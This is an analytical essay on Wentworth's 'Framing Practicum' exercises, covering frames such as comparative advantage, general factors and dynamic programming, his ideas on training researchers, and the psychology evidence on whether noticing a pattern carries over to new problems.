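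The same method works on a car, where the engine, body and air conditioner all affect cost and noise. Suppose that making the air conditioner one unit quieter costs $40, and making the engine one unit quieter costs $10. The designers can let the air conditioner get one unit louder, which saves $40, and spend $20 on making the engine two units quieter. The car is then one unit quieter and $20 cheaper. This works only if the designers can adjust the parts more or less independently. If the quieter engine were also heavier, they might have to spend the $20 saving on the suspension.

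#### Prices without anyone who wants anything

As Xenia grows more apples, it has to clear better and better banana groves, so each further apple means giving up more bananas. Yuma, switching the other way, gets fewer bananas for each apple it gives up. Suppose the two ratios meet at 0.75 bananas per apple, so that no further exchange between the orchards produces a gain. In the comments, the post's author calls this an equilibrium and the shared ratio a price.

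It is a price because the company can use it to decide which outside offers to accept. If a neighbour offers 0.8 bananas for an apple, the company should sell, since either orchard can supply the apple by growing 0.75 fewer bananas. If the neighbour asks only 0.7 bananas for an apple, the company should buy apples and grow fewer. Nobody at Fruit Co has to set the price, and the orchards need no money or preferences. The company wants fruit, and the price is how much of one fruit it must give up to grow more of the other, once it can no longer get more of both by shifting production between orchards.

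In the comments on *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, an earlier essay, Wentworth gives the general rule that each part of the system should produce whatever has the highest shared price relative to that part's cost of producing it. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3 across the whole system, and one grower could use the same resources to produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana. Those are worth 1, 2 and 0.75, so the grower should produce oranges.

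The essay applies the principle of comparative advantage to a dictator whose islands are under a trade embargo. The dictator wants as much construction as possible but has to feed the builders, and so should order the people and islands with the greatest comparative advantage in bananas to grow them. Wentworth was answering the historian Fernand Braudel, who had dismissed comparative advantage because real trade is between unequal parties. Trade between unequal parties still produces gains, though the inequality affects who gets them. For example, a monopolist with a salt mine would have no customers if people could produce salt at home as cheaply as the mine does.

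Equal ratios guarantee the best result only if each further apple means giving up at least as many bananas as the last. Wentworth mentions this assumption, which economists nearly always make, but one of the readers' examples breaks it. In the good cop, bad cop routine, one officer builds a suspect's trust and the other builds fear. The reader noted that threats work better coming from someone the suspect already fears. Suppose an officer who mixes the two approaches gets one unit of trust and one of fear, while an officer who sticks to one approach gets three units of either trust or fear. Two identical officers will get two units of each if they both mix, and three of each if they specialise in different approaches. They face the same trade-offs at the start, so someone who only compared ratios would wrongly conclude that they had nothing to gain from specialising.

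#### When the value of each fruit is known

Another reader thought Fruit Co was a bad example, because the company presumably sells its fruit at market prices and needs no special frame to do so. If an apple sells for $1 and a banana for $1.50, Xenia's manager can see that an apple is worth more than half a banana, and Yuma's manager can see that a banana is worth more than an apple. Each manager therefore makes the right choice without knowing that the other orchard exists.

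The objection is right about that case. With a market, the managers end up specialising according to comparative advantage without having to make the comparison themselves. But the frame is useful in more cases than the one the reader allows, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. A company that has promised a supermarket a certain number of apples has to work out where to grow them most cheaply, and so does the dictator with builders to feed. The frame also helps when nobody knows what the goods are worth. A car designer may not know how much a customer would pay for a quieter cabin, but a car that is both quieter and cheaper is better whatever that amount is.

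### General factors

Comparative advantage needs parts that can vary independently, but ageing makes many things in the body get worse together. It weakens the muscles and the immune system, dulls the senses and raises the risk of cancer. In *Framing Practicum*, tailcalled describes ageing as a general factor because this one variable influences so many others. An investigator may already know the factor, or may suspect one after finding many related measurements that rise and fall together. The standard example is g, the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

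The main practical question is whether a treatment acts on the factor or only on one of its effects. Grey hair is good evidence of age, but dyeing it does not make the heart healthier. tailcalled says much the same of exercise, which mostly helps the systems a person exercises and does not reverse ageing itself. A reader, Ulisse Mini, made a similar complaint about people who block distracting websites to stop procrastinating, when the cause may be a conflict between the things they want.

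Correlated measurements do not prove a common cause. The parts might be affecting one another, as when heat spreads through an object and keeps its parts at similar temperatures. tailcalled accepts this possibility but thinks people overestimate it. The parts of an object left outdoors do exchange heat, but the sun and the air mostly determine how warm they all are. This is a good answer for objects outdoors, but tailcalled concedes that it may fail where the interactions are nonlinear or where a few parts have very large effects. A particular case can be tested by changing one part and watching the rest. If strengthening someone's muscles also improves their immune system and memory, weak muscles were contributing to those other problems.

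There may also be several common causes. When DirectedEvolution offered skill as a general factor, with signs such as hours of practice, good references and a long employment history, tailcalled thought the list might contain three or more factors. Statisticians often estimate a factor by assuming its effects are unrelated once they control for it. If there are several factors, the estimate will blend them. It may still predict well, but it can mislead someone comparing two groups. Two workers could get the same skill score, one from long practice and the other from good references, and need different training.

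### Dynamic programming

The dynamic programming post in *Framing Practicum* shows how to find the shortest route from Miami to Boston by working backwards from Boston, instead of adding up the length of every possible route. On its imaginary map, the last stop before Boston is either city G, 430 miles away, or city H, 400 miles away. City F is one stop further back. Going from F to Boston through G takes 150 + 430 = 580 miles, and going through H takes 200 + 400 = 600 miles. The shortest distance from F is therefore 580 miles, and the driver can rule out going from F to H.

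The driver then moves back another stage and does the same for each city there, adding the length of each road out of it to the shortest distance to Boston from the city at the other end. If V(s) is the shortest distance from city s to Boston and d(s, t) is the length of the road from s to t, then V(s) is the smallest value of d(s, t) + V(t) among the cities t that the driver can reach next. Repeating this back to Miami gives a shortest route of 1,080 miles, compared with 1,420 miles for the route along the top of the map, through A, C, E and G.

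This saves little work on such a small map, but the saving grows quickly. With 20 stages between the two ends, two cities at each stage, and roads from each city to both cities at the next, there are more than a million routes, but working backwards takes fewer than 80 additions.

The driver can discard the road from F to H because the distance from F to Boston is the same however the driver got to F. That is no longer true if the car might run out of petrol, because a driver who reaches F with a full tank has more choices than one who reaches it with an empty tank. The state then has to include the fuel as well as the city. The post tells readers to ask what the states are, and this is the hardest of its questions to answer well, because leaving something important out of the state will produce a wrong answer that looks right.

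The post also says that dynamic programming applies when someone can break a problem into a sequence of smaller and simpler ones, which is too broad. One reader who followed this advice gave getting a degree, building a fence and making a friend as examples. A comment on these examples points out that the smaller problems must also be similar enough to the main one for the same method to solve them, which the post doesn't mention. Getting from F to Boston is a shorter version of getting from Miami to Boston, but designing a gatepost is not a smaller version of designing a fence. The discussion also describes the method as recursion plus remembering the answers. The fence doesn't fit that description either, because a builder who has worked out the hinges doesn't need the answer again, whereas every route through F can reuse the figure of 580 miles.

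## What the practice is for, and whether it works

Wentworth hopes that people who practise these frames will get better at noticing useful frames for problems they don't understand, which he explains in the introduction to *Framing Practicum* as problems whose best framing they don't already know. This is much more ambitious than finding equilibria in kitchens and apartments, and it follows from essays he published earlier in 2021 about training people for research that no existing method covers.

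### Problems without a method

In *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021), Wentworth separates problems we understand from those we don't. Engineers know how to build bridges, so a city that wants one mainly needs money and people. For fusion power and cancer, nobody can be sure that spending more money on the known methods will ever be enough. Wentworth claims that a person can specialise in the second group as a whole, since skills such as building models and finding bottlenecks carry over from one problem to the next.

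The essay's example of noticing is a card game called Proset. Each card has dots in some of several colours, and the player looks for a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. For example, a red-and-blue card, a blue-and-green card and a red-and-green card form such a set, because each colour appears twice. With 30 cards on the table, there are more than a billion possible sets. But a player can write each card as a column of ones and zeros, with a row for each colour, which makes the game a routine problem in linear algebra (finding the null space of a matrix, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0). With about as many colours as cards, a computer can solve it in tens of thousands of steps. Students practise this procedure many times in a first course on linear algebra, but get much less practice in recognising that it can solve a card game. Wentworth thinks recognition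 matters more, because someone who has recognised the problem can look up the procedure.

Wentworth had learned to do this without exercises. He kept a list of 10 or 20 problems he did not know how to solve, including ageing, beating the financial markets and building a flying broomstick, and tried each new technique on them. The essay suggests some exercises, and one of them, finding an application of an idea unlike any seen before, is almost the same as the Challenge. But Wentworth warns that he had never used exercises much outside his courses. He thought these up in a conversation with DirectedEvolution to imitate what he had done while pursuing hard problems, and thought they would probably build similar skills faster. Because he built his own skills over years of work on hard problems, his success is only indirect evidence that spending half an hour on three examples works.

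*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, from June 2021, explains why Wentworth favours training people over searching for those who already have the skills. To find someone in the top 1/32 for one skill, an employer has to test about 32 people. For three unrelated skills the number is about 33,000, and for six it is about a billion. Training someone in six skills takes only the sum of the training times for each. Real skills are correlated, which makes the search easier, but Wentworth still expects its difficulty to grow exponentially with the number of skills.

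In the same essay, Wentworth says that systematic training needs a test of whether it is working. He suspects that schools and companies train so little because anyone with such a test can more easily use it to select people who already pass. The framing exercises have no such test. Readers can count the examples they come up with, but they can't tell from the count whether they will notice an equilibrium when they meet one later.

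### An apprentice and a summer programme

Wentworth first tried the exercises on Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. According to *The Apprentice Experiment*, Aysajan would spend a few months on projects to build general skill, mostly outside AI alignment, which Wentworth thought was hard to practise in. Wentworth planned no measurements because he expected success to be obvious.

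In a later comment, Wentworth wrote that the practice on hard problems had probably never properly got going, partly because he had let Aysajan choose the problems. He also thought that they had done the framing exercises too early, and that Aysajan should first have practised keeping a concrete example in mind while reading or hearing about something abstract. Wentworth came to believe that this skill makes all technical study much more valuable.

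Wentworth kept using the exercise when he trained new alignment researchers at SERI MATS in the summer of 2022. In *MATS Models*, his account of that work, he lists it among the workshops. Stable equilibrium is the standard case, but he also recommends trying the exercise with addition, information channels, competition and agents. He gives two reasons why it should help. People who search for new applications of an idea may form a better template for recognising them, and people who have used up the obvious examples have to look at borderline ones, which shows them what is essential to the idea.

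Wentworth recommends the exercise for developing theory and for explaining other people's ideas. He does not claim that it builds research taste, the ability to judge which problems deserve attention, and he and Aysajan had worked on choosing problems separately from the exercise. Participants reported "pretty high value" from doing each workshop once, but he had no idea how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last.

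### From a frame to a gears-level model

Recognising a frame is only the start of understanding a system. Wentworth's goal is usually a gears-level model, which describes a system's internal parts and how they interact. The alternative is to treat the system as a black box and learn which inputs give good results.

*Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* uses the example of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans removed the poison through an elaborate preparation, although they did not know the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the preparation, which seemed pointless to them, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. The traditional recipe was black-box knowledge. It worked, but cooks could not tell from it which steps were safe to change. Someone who knows about the cyanide can test a new recipe, check a single dish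 or breed a safer plant.

Suppose an investigator had come across the illness before anyone knew its cause. The turnover frame would suggest looking for a substance that enters the body with food and leaves it again, and asking how long it stays. This divides the problem into parts but doesn't identify the substance. The body clears cyanide fairly quickly, using sulphur from protein, but the frame might lead the investigator to think that the poison builds up over a lifetime. The investigator would have to ask whether the damage builds up instead, and whether the patients eat enough protein, which only chemistry and medicine can answer.

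Gears-level models take a lot of work, and Wentworth calls them an investment because whoever builds one can use it again when conditions change. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, mr-hire mostly agreed, but thought that people on LessWrong should ask more often whether the investment is a good one. A frame at least makes the first step quick, since an investigator can spend ten minutes asking what flows in and out before deciding whether to spend a year on the chemistry.

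#### A frame in alignment research

While the series was still running, Wentworth described using one of its frames, comparative advantage, in his own research. *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme on what kinds of agent natural selection, AI training and competition for profit will produce. Wentworth hoped that such theorems would explain what human values are and what to look for inside a trained AI system. He suggests that newcomers pick a frame and try to apply it, among other approaches. He had been getting "surprisingly a lot of mileage" out of comparative advantage, which had given him new variants of the coherence theorems. These theorems show that if no alternative strategy could improve on an agent's bets in every case, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability.

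Wentworth does not spell out the variants there, but replacing Fruit Co with a farmer shows the connection. Suppose she can change her crops to earn $1 more in a wet year and $1 less in a dry one, or change her insurance to earn $1 less in a wet year and $2 more in a dry one. If she does both, she earns the same in a wet year and $1 more in a dry one. If no such gains remain, and she can still adjust both decisions in either direction, she must be trading wet-year dollars for dry-year dollars at the same ratio in both. She then acts as if she had given each kind of dollar a single value, which combines the chance of that kind of year with how much she would need the money in it, even if she has never thought about either.

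The frame suggested something useful to an alignment researcher, but he already knew the economics well and does not credit the exercises with the idea. It is also unclear how much the selection theorems programme has achieved, since one later reviewer who liked it had seen little research on the subject in the couple of years that followed.

### How readers received the exercises

The first exercise received 22 answers, two of them from DirectedEvolution. General Factor, by tailcalled, received four. Six weeks after publication it had only one, and tailcalled added another because the post seemed "kind of lonely". The other two arrived that autumn.

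Three of the exercises also have modest karma, LessWrong's score for a post based on readers' votes: 13 for Comparative Advantage, 22 for General Factor and 26 for Semistable Equilibrium. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* has 181 and *Selection Theorems* has 133. Wentworth's case for this kind of training has won far more approval than these three exercises, though that doesn't show the exercises are worse, since reading an essay takes less effort than doing an exercise.

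Wentworth explained why he awarded Semistable Equilibrium $40. He would have paid $10 more for a better name and a formal definition that fit the examples better. He would still have paid $20 or $30 for a worse post if doing its exercise had given him interesting ideas. He was paying mainly for the ideas, which are easier to judge than whether the exercise lastingly changes what a reader notices.

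The readers who answered were enthusiastic. Avery, who had just discovered the series, wrote that they loved it, and Elliot Callender thought the first exercise was still worth doing long after it came out. In a later LessWrong discussion about which essays to turn into exercises, one commenter listed "Various Framing Practicums" among the material to develop. But readers who got nothing from the exercise had little reason to post an answer or a comment, so the praise comes from a self-selected group.

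### Does the noticing carry over?

The case for the exercises depends on three premises: that looking for new examples trains people to notice a pattern, that they will then notice it in unfamiliar problems without a prompt, and that this improves their research. No published experiment has tested the series itself, but psychologists have studied the first two premises with other material.

The best-known experiments are by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided. In one version, students first memorised two unrelated stories and one about a general who captured a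 fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. Of those told that a story might help, 92% found the solution, compared with 20% of those who got no hint.

This supports Wentworth's view that noticing is the hard part, since nearly all the students could use the story once they knew it was relevant. It also means that remembering a good example is not enough. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories with the same kind of solution and describe how they were alike. About 45% then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with about 21% of those who had read one such story and an unrelated one. People whose descriptions stated the shared principle clearly did best, although they may simply have been better at this sort of problem.

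Later research on comparison has had similar results. *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner, 1999) found that business students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy the cases illustrated as students who studied the same cases separately. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found an average benefit of half a standard deviation.

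A reader who finishes a Challenge has three cases that would be ideal to compare, but the rules do not require a comparison, and the Bonus Exercise treats each case separately. The reader could easily add a sentence on what all three have in common.

The evidence on inventing examples is less encouraging. In *Which Technique Is Most Effective for Learning Declarative Concepts?* (2018), Amanda Zamary and Katherine Rawson taught students ten concepts from social psychology. Some students studied provided examples, and others made up their own. Two days later, the first group was better at classifying new examples, and had spent less time learning. The students knew to look for the concepts, so the test did not measure whether they would notice one unprompted. Still, if recognition is the aim, studying varied, correct examples may be a better use of half an hour than searching for three new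 ones, at least for someone who has only just met the idea.

Wentworth compares the practice to trigger-action patterns, but research on similar plans bears mainly on the action step and hardly at all on the trigger step. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), reviewed 94 tests of plans such as "when I finish breakfast, I will take my pill". These plans helped people reach their goals by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for so little effort. A plan like this can help people remember to ask what would shift an equilibrium once they have seen one. Recognising an equilibrium is harder than noticing that breakfast is over, because an equilibrium has no fixed appearance and may be a marble at rest or a steady number of burning houses.

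Practising stable equilibrium might help someone notice stable equilibria. A general talent for framing unfamiliar problems is a much broader goal, and attempts to train broad abilities have a poor record. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Giovanni Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier reviews of memory training, chess, music and video games, and found zero effect on abilities unlike the trained ones after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias. The exercises teach particular ideas rather than general capacity, so this result does not refute them, but it is a good reason to expect the narrow benefit rather than the broad one.

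#### From noticing to better research

Wentworth argues in *The Apprentice Experiment* that a lack of specialist knowledge is never the obstacle to solving a problem nobody understands, because otherwise specialists could solve it. That doesn't follow, because the missing knowledge may not exist yet. One commenter on *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* pointed out that Wentworth's unsolved problems are mostly ones where experiments are expensive or sometimes unethical. A fusion researcher who needs a billion-dollar machine to see how a plasma behaves will not get far by becoming better at recognising equilibria.

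adamShimi made a different objection there. Proset is already a well-defined problem, whereas the first computer scientists had to work out what a computation even is, and recognising a known technique looks less useful for that. Wentworth replied that finding a good smaller problem inside a hard one is itself a matter of framing, even in mathematics, where many supposed simplifications leave the hard part untouched. That may be so, but it makes the research skill broader than the one in the exercises, which give the reader the frame and ask for situations. A researcher has the situation and has to find the frame.

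In another LessWrong discussion, about training general thinking skills, a sceptic guessed that about 95% of any useful method for breaking down a skill would be specific to the field. The manioc example fits this guess well, since most of the work there was chemistry and medicine. A frame could still save the researcher a long search in the wrong place, and doing so even once might justify half an hour of practice.

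### Rewarding wrong answers

Readers who post three examples get an upvote even if some are wrong. This could train them to see the pattern where it does not exist. Suppose someone meets 100 problems in a year, and stable equilibrium is the right frame for ten of them. Before practising, they spot three of the ten and wrongly apply the frame to two other problems. Afterwards they spot eight but wrongly apply it to 20 others, so the share of their uses that are wrong rises from two in five to 20 in 28. *Cult of equilibrium* makes much the same complaint about people who tell one another to solve for the equilibrium.

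The series can reasonably reply that people should produce ideas first and judge them later. A false alarm does little harm if someone spends five minutes checking it, whereas a frame that never comes to mind cannot help. Posting in public also lets other readers correct mistakes, as a commenter did with habryka's heavy rock example. Unchecked frames are dangerous because people use a frame to decide what to ignore, and someone who believes that the rock always returns to its old weight will ignore the effect of a chisel.

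The series' rules discourage commenters from picking weak examples apart, which makes checking less likely. Readers also can't rely on checking their own answers. In a 2016 study by Zamary, Rawson and John Dunlosky, students were overconfident when grading examples they had made up, and showing them the correct definitions did not help. By contrast, when participants in some of Wentworth's MATS workshops practised giving concrete examples, he wanted their partners to complain constantly that the examples were too vague. He reported that "approximately 100% of people" were not annoying enough about it. A partner like that would suit the framing exercises too, after the three examples are written down.

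Readers can also collect cases where the frame fails, as adamShimi did with chess and jazz. The most useful ones seem to fit at first. The number of burning houses and the weight of a rock both stay nearly constant, but only the first is a stable equilibrium, so comparing them teaches the definition better than two good examples would. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* suggests a similar exercise, in which people say which of several possible causes they can rule out.

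Failures can also be valuable in research. Wentworth tried to apply the coherence theorems to financial markets, but they did not fit because they assume an agent without internal state. Working out why led him to the idea that a market acts like a group of agents with separate goals, which accepts a change only if it makes none of them worse off.
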